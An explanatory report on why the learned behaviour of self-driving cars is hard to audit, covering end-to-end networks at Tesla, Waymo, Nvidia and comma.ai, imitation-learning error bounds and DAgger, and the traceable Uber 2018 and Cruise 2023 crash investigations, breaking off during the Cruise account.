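# Safety risks of self-driving cars whose learned behaviour cannot be audited

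## How a car learns to drive, and what auditing it would mean

A self-driving car uses a computer to do some or all of the steering, braking and accelerating. Cameras, and on some cars radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance by bouncing laser light off objects), record the surroundings many times a second, and software turns the recordings into commands for the steering and brakes. For about two decades, engineers wrote much of that software by hand as rules. Since about 2024, neural networks have done most of this work at the leading companies. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants, which a training program sets by working through examples. Nobody writes down what the network will do at a crossing, so engineers and regulators have no written rules to check. A fault can go unnoticed until the car encounters an unusual street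 or unusual light, and after a crash the manufacturer may be unable to say what caused it.

A learned driving system is driving software whose behaviour comes wholly or largely from trained neural networks. Auditing one means examining it well enough to say what it will do, why it acted as it did, or whether a fault has been fixed.

How much an audit matters depends on who is watching the road. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sets out the usual scale, with six levels from 0 (no automation) to 5 (a system that can drive wherever a human could). Levels 2 and 4 matter most here. In a supervised system (Level 2), the car steers and controls its speed while a human driver watches for hazards and takes over when necessary. A driverless system (Level 4) does all of the driving and handles its own failures, without relying on a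 person to step in. It may drive only within its operating domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which its makers designed it. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle that runs at low speed in designated urban centres.

The level applies to the feature in use, so one car can operate at Level 2 on one trip and Level 4 on another. It describes the role the designers intended for the feature, not how well the feature performs. A Level 4 car does not necessarily drive better than a Level 2 car, but it has no human supervising it to catch its mistakes.

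### One braking decision, two designs

Suppose a child runs out from behind a parked van, twenty metres ahead of a car travelling at 40 kilometres an hour. The car will cover that distance in 1.8 seconds.

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes how a classical modular system would handle this with a sequence of separate parts. The sensors record camera frames and laser returns. Localization works out where the car is on its map. Perception detects the child in the sensor data, labels the child "pedestrian" and estimates position and velocity. Prediction extends the child's path a few seconds into the future, across the lane. Planning searches for a path and a speed that avoid the collision, and here selects hard braking. Control converts the plan into brake pressure.

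An engineer can read the logged output of each stage. If the log contains no pedestrian, perception failed. If it contains a pedestrian whose predicted path stays safely on the pavement, prediction failed. If both are right but the plan was to keep driving, the planner failed, and if the planner is hand-written code, the engineer can find the line responsible.

A modular system can still be opaque, because each part may use machine learning, and perception usually does. In that case, the log lets investigators trace the failure to the perception network, but it doesn't show why the network missed the child. The cause might have been the van's shadow, the colour of a raincoat, or too few running children in the training data.

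Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI team, has given two conference talks on the alternative, the end-to-end network. The first, *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (Elluswamy, 2025), describes a single large network that takes in raw video and produces the next steering and acceleration command, with no explicit step that lists vehicles or road edges. Thirty seconds of video from seven or eight cameras, with route and speed data, comes to roughly two billion tokens (the small units of data a network processes), from which the network produces two. When the child appears, a patch of pixels changes, the change passes through many layers of arithmetic, and the acceleration command turns sharply negative. No programmer has defined a variable called "child" anywhere in between. An engineer can inspect the video, the command and the numbers between them, but those numbers are unlabelled.

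Tesla's partial remedy is to have the same network produce extra outputs, such as the positions of objects, the state of traffic lights, a 3D reconstruction of the scene or a description in plain English. In the talk *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, Elluswamy (2026) compared these outputs to reasoning traces. If the car acts wrongly, he said, developers can use them to look for the point where its interpretation of the scene failed. He also said that such checks allow guarantees about rare situations.

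A correct box around the child shows that the network held information about the child, but not that this information caused the braking. Elluswamy himself warned that a network with so many inputs might treat shaking tree branches as a reason to brake. A network with that defect could still draw a perfect box around every pedestrian in the street.

One reason to give up the interfaces between modules is that they lose information. A perception module passes on a short list of objects and discards everything else, including much of its own uncertainty. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) add in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that engineers often tune perception for detection scores that have little to do with good planning. Elluswamy's main argument is that the judgement people want from a driver is too hard to write in code. One of his videos shows a Tesla steering into an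 empty oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle. A programmer would have to specify how bad it is to cross the line and how bad it is to hit the puddle, then do the same for thousands of other small dilemmas. He said Tesla tried the modular approach first because it was so much easier to debug, and dropped it because of this difficulty.

### What training changes

The adjustable constants in a network are its weights. Each artificial neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results, applies a simple fixed function and passes the answer on. Current driving networks have billions of weights. The Chinese motoring blog 车界通识 (2026) reports in *FSD v15和Robotaxi是同款系统，无人出租要普及了吗？* that version 15 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software (FSD) increased the number of parameters, which are mostly weights, from about 1 billion to about 10 billion. Nebot and Berrio Perez give a similar size for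 Alpamayo, an open driving model from the chipmaker Nvidia.

Training usually begins with imitation learning, in which the network learns to reproduce what human drivers did in recorded situations. Take a recorded moment *s*, with its camera images, and the action *a* that the human took, say a certain pressure on the brake. The network with weights *w* computes its own action, *f*(*s*; *w*). In the simplest version the training program measures the error as

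L(*w*) = average of (*f*(*s*; *w*) − *a*)² over all recorded moments

and then moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error:

*w* ← *w* − η · ∂L/∂*w*

where η sets the size of the step. The program repeats this an enormous number of times. In an end-to-end network the correction runs from the steering and braking output all the way back to the layers that first receive the pixels, so that the error in the final action shapes everything before it.

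A network trained to imitate human drivers handles ordinary driving decently but is weak wherever human examples are scarce. In a second stage, reinforcement learning, the network drives, often in simulation, and training adjusts its weights to raise its score. Nebot and Berrio Perez list wider safety margins, smoothness and fewer human interventions among the things that score well. People write the scoring formula, and an auditor can read it to learn what the developers wanted, but not what the network ended up doing.

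American drivers must stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off. Hand-written software would state that rule in a line or two, such as "if a school bus ahead has its stop arm out, stop and wait." An auditor could find the line and check what counts as a bus. In a neural network, training on clips of people stopping behind buses slightly adjusts billions of weights, and training on clips of red lights, roundabouts and puddles adjusts the same weights. A single weight of 0.0137 plays some part in both stopping for buses and keeping to the lane. An auditor can't interpret that number by itself, or a printout of all ten billion weights.

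Elluswamy's 2026 talk included a passenger's video of a driverless Tesla in Houston that stopped for a school bus, waited for the children to get out and drove on. The car was right to stop, but the video doesn't show which cue it used. The network might respond to the flashing lights, the sign on the stop arm, yellow paint, children near the kerb, or other cars that have already stopped. These nearly always occur together in training clips, so training does little to favour one over another. If a bus with broken lights stopped on an empty road, a network that relied on the lights or on other cars might not stop.

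Philip Koopman, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, made the same point a decade ago in IEEE Spectrum's *Why AI Makes It Hard to Prove That Self-Driving Cars Are Safe*. If the pedestrians used in training all wear orange safety shirts, the car may be learning to recognise people or orange shirts, and anyone who looks inside the model to find out which will see only "statistical numbers". The article also describes a Google network that recognised dumbbells only when an arm was attached. Researchers have since built tools that recover part of what happens inside driving networks, but they have to run experiments because they can't get this information by reading the model.

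### Three senses of audit

People who say that a learned driver "cannot be audited" may mean any of three things, and the evidence for each is different.

One is **prediction**, which means saying what the car will do in a situation that nobody has tried. An example is whether a car whose training clips contain few horse riders will slow down and pass wide when it meets one at dusk. Prediction is difficult because of distribution shift, a difference between the situations on which developers trained the network and those it meets on the road. Koopman's example was a car trained in summer, when nobody wore a hat, that later encounters someone wearing one. A car can also cause the shift itself, since a small steering error puts it in a position that careful human drivers rarely recorded, where it is more likely to make another error.

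Networks can sometimes handle conditions they were not trained on. Elluswamy said that Tesla first shipped its software in China without any Chinese training data, and he showed a car there backing up along a narrow mountain road until an oncoming vehicle could pass. The clip suggests that these networks do more than replay their training examples. But Tesla picked it for a keynote, so it does not show how often the software fails. An auditor would need to predict which unfamiliar conditions will make a network fail, and inspecting the weights does not make that possible.

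**Explanation** means working out why a car did something after the event. Suppose a car brakes hard on an empty motorway and the lorry behind runs into it. In a modular system, the log may show that the car mistook a figure on a billboard for a pedestrian, which partly explains the braking. With an end-to-end network, investigators depend on extra outputs, such as a 3D reconstruction of the scene. Elluswamy's example was a car that parks too close to a white car. Engineers can check the reconstruction to see whether the network had the geometry wrong, but if the reconstruction is right, they still don't know why the car parked too close. If they ask the network for a reason in plain English, its answer is another output, which may sound sensible but have nothing to do with what caused the car's behaviour.

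Auditing also includes **confirming a repair**. In one Tesla case, the car passed too close to a pedestrian walking a dog at night, and the human driver intervened. Engineers replayed the scene with newer software, and the car left more room. This test is useful, but it covers only that pedestrian on that street, and the replay runs inside a simulator that is itself a neural network trained to generate video. It doesn't show whether the car now gives room to a jogger in the rain.

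Retraining can also disturb behaviour that used to be correct, because the car uses the weights that changed for the dog walker in every other situation too. Engineers call this a regression. Elluswamy spoke of a "whack-a-mole problem" and argued that training one large model on all the data at once is the way to avoid it, though he still wanted good evaluation to catch any regressions that remain. Changes to hand-written code can cause regressions too, but a programmer who changes one line can at least see which other parts of the program use it.

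### Tesla and Waymo in 2025 and 2026

Waymo, the robotaxi company that shares a parent with Google, has a reputation for relying on lidar, detailed maps and hand-written rules, while Tesla is known for using cameras and a single network. Tesla's reputation is roughly accurate. Nebot and Berrio Perez date the change to version 12 of FSD, in 2024, when one network replaced thousands of lines of C++ code, and they put version 14 at about thirty times the scale of version 12. Version 15, which began to reach early-access customers in November 2026, has a new display that shows the driver the car's planned turns and parking spots, but not the reasons for them. Tesla also claims a 25-fold improvement in critical interventions but, as Nedelea pointed out in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto*, does not give the starting figure.

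Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes three large networks. A sensor fusion encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data and reacts quickly. A vision-language model, trained with Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes. For example, it can prompt the car to turn round when a vehicle ahead is on fire, even if the lane beside it is clear. A "world decoder" takes in the results of both, predicts what other road users will do and proposes a path. Waymo trains the three networks together, with corrections passing back through all of them. Because these networks are too large to fit in a car, Waymo then trains smaller ones to copy them, a process called distillation. An auditor would therefore have to examine the smaller networks.

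Drawing on that post, Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* argued that the two companies have largely converged. Its strongest evidence comes from Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo, who said that "end-to-end" describes how engineers train a system and doesn't specify how many parts it has. Guan and colleagues use the term in much the same way. The article suggests that without its sensor fusion encoder, Waymo's system would look very similar to Tesla's. Even the objects that the encoder passes on are probably not fully readable by a person. The article infers from an earlier Waymo research paper that each object is represented as a string of numbers in a format the network learned during training.

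The argument holds for how the companies build and train their networks, but it is weaker on auditing, where the companies still differ. Waymo's networks also produce explicit objects and road layouts, and engineers who know what was in a scene can check the encoder's list against it. While the car is driving, a separate validation layer uses these outputs to check each proposed path before the car follows it. Elluswamy says that Tesla's extra outputs are there to help training and debugging, and that only the control commands matter on the road.

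Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) presents the validation layer as the answer to the "black box" of pure end-to-end driving. The same post says the layer is AI-based and draws on reinforcement learning. The layer enforces hard limits from physics and traffic law, which a person could presumably read, but some of the judgement about whether a path is dangerous seems to come from another trained network. Both companies are describing their own products and have a commercial interest in presenting them well. Understanding AI suggests that Tesla and the British start-up Wayve may play down the modular parts of their systems because investors like the simpler story.

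The companies also disagree about whether to build a driverless system by improving a driver-assistance system. Waymo calls this approach "a false summit", while Tesla is attempting it. In June 2026 Elluswamy said Tesla's supervised software was in 1.3 million vehicles. A month later he told investors that early builds of version 15 were already running in robotaxis without supervision, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *特斯拉FSD v15早期版本已上路，Robotaxi车队率先搭载* (2026). The customer fleet gives Tesla a large supply of marked mistakes, since the car has probably done something wrong whenever a driver grabs the wheel. Supervised miles are harder to use as evidence about a driverless car, because a good record under supervision reflects both the network and the driver. Nebot and Berrio Perez insist that any safety case for supervised driving, the structured argument that a system is safe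 enough, must count the human's attention as part of the system.

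## The first learned cars on public roads: comma.ai and Nvidia in 2016

In early 2016, the start-up comma.ai and a research group at the chipmaker Nvidia in Holmdel, New Jersey, were driving on American roads in cars steered by neural networks trained on human driving. The hacker George Hotz had founded comma.ai in 2015. Dean Pomerleau's ALVINN, a tiny network by today's standards, had already steered a car on public roads around 1989, but the 2016 teams had far more data and computing power. Their cars drew objections about auditing that still apply to the much larger networks of 2026.

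### Nvidia's car

Nvidia's network took in images from one forward-facing camera and output a single number, 1/*r*, where *r* is the radius of the turn in metres (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016, *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*). On a straight road the radius is infinite, which a computer handles badly, whereas 1/*r* passes smoothly through zero between a left turn and a right turn. The network had no output for speed or braking.

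By 28 March 2016 the team had recorded about 72 hours of human driving, mostly in central New Jersey, by day and night and in rain, fog and snow. They kept only the stretches where the driver stayed in a lane, and included extra frames from bends so that the network would not just learn to drive straight. They used the simplest form of imitation learning, training the network to minimise the squared error between its steering and the driver's. The network had about 250,000 parameters. Nvidia was calling it PilotNet by the time it published *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning* (2017).

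Careful drivers rarely drift towards the edge of the road, so recordings of their driving could not by themselves teach the network how to steer back. Bojarski and colleagues therefore added two more cameras. A picture from the left-hand camera looks roughly like what the central camera would see if the car were further to the left. The team fed that picture to the network as if it came from the central camera, and paired it with a steering command that would return the car to its proper position in two seconds.

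For other shifts, and for cars pointing the wrong way, the team warped the nearest camera's image, treating everything below the horizon as flat ground and everything above it as infinitely far away. This distorted cars, poles, trees and buildings, but they found that it did little harm to training.

They tested the network first in a simulator built from about three hours of recorded video, covering 100 miles. After each steering command, the simulator warped the next frame to match where the car would now be. Whenever the simulated car strayed more than a metre from the centre of the lane, the simulator counted one human intervention and put the car back. The team assumed that a real intervention would take six seconds and defined

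autonomy = (1 − number of interventions × 6 seconds / elapsed seconds) × 100%

so ten interventions in 600 seconds give 90%.

On the road, Nvidia measured the share of time in which the car steered itself, leaving out lane changes and turns from one road to another. On a typical drive from Holmdel to Atlantic Highlands, the car steered itself about 98% of the time. If each takeover lasted six seconds, as Nvidia assumed in its simulator tests, the driver took over about once every five minutes. The car also drove ten miles on the Garden State Parkway, a divided highway, with no takeovers, but ten miles is very little evidence. A car that needed help every 3.3 miles on average would still go ten miles without it about one time in twenty.

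Bojarski and colleagues wrote that nobody can cleanly separate the parts of a network like theirs that recognise the road from the parts that steer. They listed finding methods to verify their network's robustness as future work. The network was small, but it was no easier to interpret than one thousands of times larger.

### comma.ai's car

Brad Templeton, a writer on self-driving cars who also advised the lidar maker Quanergy, rode in comma.ai's car in February 2016. In *comma.ai's neural network car and the hot new technology in robocars*, Templeton (2016) describes a network that used camera images to adjust steering and speed, with very little conventional code around it. The company used lidar during training to show the network where other vehicles were, but the network drove from the camera alone. The network also output estimates of their positions, so developers could check part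 of its perception.

The company's earliest attempt had been simpler and did not work. Hotz, writing as geohot (2023) in *Imitation Learning*, recalled a network that predicted the steering angle from the image and nothing else. On a motorway it drove for perhaps ten seconds and then drifted to one side of the lane. comma.ai's fix was a second network that estimated the positions of the left and right lane lines. Averaging the two positions shows how far the car is from the centre, and the software used that distance to correct the first network's steering:

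steering = *f*(image) − α × (distance from lane centre)

where α sets the strength of the correction. This combination went into the first version of openpilot, the company's driving software.

Hotz came to regard the lane lines as comma.ai's "original sin". A sensor can measure a steering angle, but people have to decide what counts as a lane line, and plenty of drivable roads have none. This reliance on human judgement also made the lane estimate useful to an auditor, because anyone can look at a picture of the road and see whether the estimate is right.

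### Why small copying errors grow

Suppose each decision leaves the car one centimetre from where a human driver would have put it. If the errors are randomly to the left or right, they partly cancel, and after 100 decisions (ten seconds of driving, at ten decisions a second) the car is typically about ten centimetres off. If they are all to the same side, it is a metre off. Hotz found that the errors are almost always correlated. Even random errors add up without limit if nothing corrects them.

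Developers usually test a network by comparing its output with recordings they kept out of training, which makes this growth in error hard to see. The human driver in a recording keeps correcting the car's position, so the network's errors do not change the next image as they would on the road. Hotz's steering network could score very well on this test and still be unable to drive.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Take a drive of *T* decisions, each with a cost between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as possible). Let ε be the probability that the network's action differs from the human's, measured in the situations that the human gets into. Then

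expected cost of the network's drive ≤ expected cost of the human's drive + *T*²ε

The network can make its first mistake at any of *T* decisions, with a probability of about ε at each. After a mistake, the car may be somewhere the human driver never took it, so the training data don't cover it. In the worst case, every remaining decision is also wrong, for a total of up to *T* mistakes. Multiplying the *T* opportunities for a first mistake by ε and by the *T* mistakes that could result gives *T*²ε.

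A car that makes ten decisions a second makes *T* = 600 decisions in a minute of driving. If it gets one in 10,000 wrong (ε = 0.0001) and every mistake stays isolated, the expected number of extra bad decisions in that minute is *T*ε = 0.06, or about one every 17 minutes. The bound allows *T*²ε = 360,000 × 0.0001 = 36, which is 600 times as many. For a two-minute drive, *T*ε doubles to 0.12 and *T*²ε quadruples to 144.

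The figure of 36 is an upper bound. Researchers have constructed problems in which the total error grows with the square of *T*, so nobody can prove a generally better bound from ε alone. Recovery is easier on most roads than in those problems, and a car ten centimetres off centre usually has time to return. Where a real car falls between 0.06 and 36 depends on what its network does once the car is out of position, and recordings of good human driving contain very little information about that.

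Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. A human drives, and the network trains on the recording. Then the network drives, and the human labels the situations it got itself into with the action they would have taken. The developers add these examples to the original data, train the network again on everything, and repeat the cycle. With enough rounds, and leaving aside a small constant, the bound becomes

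expected cost of the network's drive ≤ expected cost of the human's drive + *uT*ε

Here ε is the error rate in the situations that the network itself reaches, and *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if a human takes over immediately afterwards. If *u* is 1, the bound on the extra cost in the example falls from 36 to 0.06, and if *u* is 5, it falls to 0.3. But a human can't undo some mistakes, such as steering into an oncoming lorry. For those, *u* can be as large as *T*, which brings the bound back to 36. The improvement also assumes that the network is right as often in awkward positions as it was in tidy ones, which is harder to achieve.

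Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in a racing game whose track floats in space, so a badly steered kart falls off. A controller trained only on a human's laps did not improve with more laps, because the laps were nearly all alike and never showed how to recover. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off altogether after 15 rounds of training. In a second game, Super Mario Bros., the ordinary copying method often left Mario stuck against an obstacle. The expert always jumped from a distance, so the training data had no examples of getting past an obstacle from right beside it.

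Nvidia's shifted images provided some of the benefit of DAgger without having a partly trained network drive on a road. But engineers had to choose in advance which mistakes to simulate, and they chose sideways shifts and wrong headings. Those images would have done little to correct a network that tended to follow the edge line into a motorway exit.

### Repair and blame

Templeton called comma.ai's approach "both interesting and frightening". He worried mainly about what happens after an error, because the developers would generally not know why the network had made it. They could add training data until the error went away and replay every recorded scenario to check that nothing else had broken, but they would still struggle to rule out a regression in a situation nobody had recorded.

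Karl Iagnemma, founder of the self-driving taxi company nuTonomy, had the same worry. In MIT Technology Review's *If a Driverless Car Goes Bad We May Never Know Why*, he called the output of a learned driving system "a fairly inscrutable function". Despite its headline, the article described finding the image feature behind an error as hard, "though not impossible".

comma.ai's later history supports the more careful version. In 2017 openpilot steered slightly too far to the right, and for months nobody at the company could explain it. Its engineers eventually found the cause in the training data. The labels depended on a gyroscope whose readings shifted as the device warmed up, in the same direction on every device, so the network had correctly learned a drift that was present in its examples. In 2019 drivers complained that their cars were leaving clearly marked lanes. The engineers traced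 that fault to sunlight on the bonnet, which the labelling software had mistaken for a painted line. They found both causes by examining data and didn't need to interpret any weights. They then had to retrain the network, which raised Templeton's question again: what else had the retraining changed?

He thought conventional software had the same problem, because a hand-written driving system is also too complex for anyone to judge by reading it. Predicting how either kind will behave on the road therefore comes down to testing. The tests may be the same for both if the standard is a million kilometres with fewer than two incidents, along with every difficult situation that developers have recorded or simulated. In a reply to a reader, he added that conventional code is easier to explain and repair. Most of the effort in a fix goes into testing it, and when engineers can use a log to trace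 an error to a particular bug, they can be sure much sooner that they have removed it.

Templeton also pointed out what he called a "perverse" legal advantage of neural networks. Negligence means making a mistake that a diligent person would have avoided. After a crash, lawyers might find a classic programming mistake in conventional code and argue that the programmer or the testers were careless. With a neural network, they may have no such mistake to point to, so a company that knows less about its own system may be harder to blame. He acknowledged that a court might decide that using a neural network at all was negligent.

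The advantage is probably smaller than he suggested. Identifiable people mislabel data or leave complaints unexplained for months, and a lawyer could ask about those failures without understanding the network.

### The regulator's letter

In October 2016 comma.ai was preparing to sell the comma one, a device that would let certain Hondas drive themselves part of the time. That month the company began calling its project an "advanced driver assistance system" instead of a self-driving car. In such a system, the human is responsible for watching the road. About a week later the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, wrote to the company. Hotz announced on Twitter that he was cancelling the product.

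Hackaday read the letter as a warning not to release software that might endanger lives, while Robohub's *the delicate balance between brilliance safety and arrogance* described it as a strongly worded query with a special order attached, which is a legal demand for information and not a ban. The cancellation left open what a small company could have told a regulator about the safety of a network that its own developers could not fully explain.

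### What comma.ai sells in 2026

comma.ai stayed in the business. Its current device, the comma four, costs $999 and sits on the windscreen, with built-in cameras and a computer running openpilot. It plugs into the car's own electronics and works through the factory controls for steering and speed. It is a supervised system, and a camera checks that the driver is paying attention. Anyone can read openpilot's source code, but this does not tell them what the network has learned.

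comma.ai has replaced the training method it used in 2016. According to its release note *openpilot 0.11*, the company began shipping networks in 2021 that used no lane lines or other hand-coded features. They learned by driving in a simulator that, like Nvidia's, altered recorded images to match the car's new position. In version 0.11, the simulator became a neural network that generates driving video. The driving network therefore experiences the results of its own errors during training, as in DAgger. A second model, which has access to what happened next in the original recording, supplies the corrections. Customers provide much of the training data, and in the notes for *openpilot 0.10.3* the company invites them to upload their drives.

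Nvidia has moved in the same direction. Nvidia's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* presents a driving model with 32 billion parameters, 128,000 times as many as the model in its 2016 car. It also presents tools for closed-loop training, in which the model's actions determine what it sees next.

A simulator's faults can affect the behaviour of a network trained in it. At one stage comma.ai's network did not settle at a sensible motorway speed, and the engineers found that the simulator did not tip the car forward under braking, as a real car does. After they corrected this, two of six test runs reached the right speed, compared with none of nine before.

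openpilot constrains its network with simple rules that people wrote and can read. Separate software checks every message the device sends to the car against fixed limits. The driver can take over by pressing a pedal or the cancel button. IT之家's *第三方后装智驾闯大祸* (2026) reported that comma.ai also limits how hard openpilot can brake or accelerate. On some cars openpilot only steers, and the factory cruise control still handles speed and braking, according to 汽车商业评论's *三人死亡，这家想做自动驾驶界“安卓”的公司被查* (2026).

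Such limits are much easier to audit than a network. They are a basic runtime guard against sudden violent commands, but they can't make the car brake for something the network has missed. A limit on braking also lengthens emergency stops. If the limit were 3.5 metres per second squared, a car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour would need about 110 metres to stop, compared with about 48 metres in an emergency stop at 8 metres per second squared. To stop in a shorter distance than the limit allows, the driver has to brake.

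On 21 September 2026 NHTSA opened an investigation into comma.ai's last three devices and openpilot, covering about 30,000 units. Lambert (2026) reports in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* that the crashes killed three people and injured eleven others, and that all five involved stopped or slow-moving vehicles in the car's own lane. The agency's early view is that openpilot "may not have adequately detected or responded to" those vehicles. comma.ai already warns on its website that stationary vehicles in the lane can impair its cruise control. Speed control is also the less mature half of the software. In the notes for *openpilot 0.10*, released in 2025, the company still labelled the network's full control of speed "Experimental".

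In February 2026 a Toyota RAV4 in Louisiana hit a parked police car that had its warning lights on, and two passengers in the Toyota died. IT之家 reported that the Toyota was running FrogPilot, a version of openpilot modified by outside developers. The investigation has not reached a finding, and the cause may be difficult to establish for reasons that have little to do with neural networks. Modified versions can change openpilot's limits as well as how it drives. The release notes of FrogPilot (2025) include a 60% increase in the steering limit for one family of Subarus, although nothing connects that change to the crash. 汽车商业评论 pointed out that a device can be switched on without controlling the car, and that different systems may have been controlling the steering and the brakes. For each crash, investigators have to work out which software was running and whether it controlled the brakes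 before they can ask why the network missed a parked car.

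## Two crashes that could be traced: Uber in 2018 and Cruise in 2023

In two earlier crashes, investigators knew which software was driving and had its logs. An Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, and a driverless Cruise taxi dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street in October 2023. Both cars had separate perception, prediction and planning stages and recorded what each one produced. Investigators could therefore say which stage had failed and, in several places, which written rule had made the failure dangerous. They could explain much less about why the software misread what its sensors recorded.

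### Tempe: the last 5.6 seconds

Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide, street-lit road at 9:58 p.m., away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own sensors and software, travelling at about 44 miles an hour with an Uber operator in the driver's seat. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, at a distance of about 107 metres. The log then shows this sequence:

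| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stays still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Continues along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Continues along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stays still, partly in the car's lane |
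| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The system detected Herzberg continuously, but whenever it changed an object's classification, its prediction stage ignored that object's earlier positions. She had been walking steadily towards the car's lane for three seconds when her label changed to "bicycle", and the software treated her as a new object that was standing still. A tenth of a second later it had some history again, but it then applied a separate rule, which assumed that a bicycle in a traffic lane is travelling along that lane.

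The software never labelled her a pedestrian. Even if it had, it was not built to expect that pedestrians might cross away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing from a person's observed movement, but only while it continued to label that person a pedestrian.

The software planned to steer around Herzberg 1.5 seconds before impact, but by 1.2 seconds it no longer could. Uber's software treated this as an emergency, which Uber defined as a situation that needed braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or a build-up of braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, the software held back its braking for one second, without warning the operator, while it checked that the hazard was real. Uber had added this delay because it was worried about false alarms. After the delay, the software would brake to its limit only if that could prevent the collision. Braking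 could no longer do so, so 0.2 seconds before impact the system sounded an alert and began a gentle slowdown. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour.

Removing the delay alone would have changed little, because Uber's limits also made the braking force build up slowly. The car covered about 22 metres in its last 1.2 seconds. By a rough calculation that ignores any lag in the brakes, braking at once under those limits would have cut the impact speed only to about 35 miles an hour. After the crash Uber quadrupled the permitted rate of build-up. With that change, the same calculation gives an impact speed of about 23 miles an hour.

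The Volvo also had its own automatic emergency brake, but Uber's system switched it off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and the brake unit had no way to choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk across the road with the factory brake on. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at under 10 miles an hour in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, repeated the test on a closed track with a dummy, and a standard XC90 either avoided it or slowed substantially.

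The NTSB gave the operator's inattention as the probable cause. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before impact. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond. The NTSB also blamed Uber's safety culture. The self-driving division had no safety department, no formal safety plan and no manager whose only job was safety. About five months before the crash, it had cut the crew in each car from two people to one, which let it run more cars. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the video.

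Uber's trainers used motorised dummies to prepare operators for people crossing in the middle of a block, so the company knew that people did this. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times.

### What the Tempe log could not explain

Engineers had written the rules about tracking history, crossing pedestrians and braking, and could read and change those rules. The system's changing labels are harder to explain. The NTSB notes that automated driving relies on machine learning, which developers generally use for classification, but it does not say which parts of Uber's system had learned their behaviour. In one passage it attributes the missing "pedestrian" label to the lack of a crosswalk, while elsewhere it describes software that could identify pedestrians but did not expect them to cross there. It never explains why the system classified the same woman as a vehicle 4.2 seconds before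 impact and as a bicycle at 2.6 seconds.

Uber made the car safer without that explanation. It changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changed, to allow for people crossing mid-block, and to brake even when braking could only make a crash less severe. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, a later version recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 88 metres away and started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. As with Tesla's dog walker, the simulation covers only one street on one night. But the new tracking rule applies to every object the car tracks, and an engineer can confirm that by reading the code.

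### San Francisco: the second movement

Cruise was General Motors' robotaxi subsidiary. On the evening of 2 October 2023, one of its cars, with nobody inside, set off from a traffic light beside a human-driven Nissan. A woman crossing against the signal passed in front of the Cruise car and stopped in the Nissan's lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her and threw her in front of the Cruise car, and the Nissan's driver fled.

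Cruise (2024) published two investigations it had commissioned. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined the company's dealings with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent looked for the technical cause. Exponent used Cruise's replay software to examine the car's perception, prediction and planning data frame by frame. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined the timelines from both reports and was harsher about the car's design.

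A deep-learning model correctly predicted that the woman would be out of the lane before the Cruise car arrived, and the car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 miles an hour while she was still crossing its lane. Koopman considers this acceleration inconsistent with California's rule that drivers slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. When the Cruise car was 4.8 seconds from hitting her, its predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan were consistent with a collision. But the software compared each path only with the Cruise car's own route, so it did not check whether the two might hit each other.

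The Nissan struck her 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did. She landed in the Cruise car's lane 0.78 seconds before the second impact. By then the software was tracking her only intermittently. It braked for an unidentified obstacle 0.25 seconds before impact, and the car hit her at 18.6 miles an hour.

Exponent concluded that a human driver would probably have hit her too, and that the Cruise car might not have avoided her even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision. Its own figures make the second conclusion hard to accept. Exponent calculated that the car could have stopped in time if it had braked when she landed about 6.5 metres ahead. When the Nissan hit her, the Cruise car was still roughly 23 metres from where it would reach her. Koopman argues that the car should already have treated a pedestrian stranded in the next lane as a warning sign.

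After the impact, the car's collision detector used the last tracking data to classify the collision. Just before impact, the lidar sensors supplying those data had detected only the woman's raised leg, off to one side, so the detector recorded a side impact. Under Cruise's written rules, a side impact required the car to pull over to the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop. The car was already in that lane, but Cruise's map had the lane's edge mislabelled, so the software kept searching for a place to stop.

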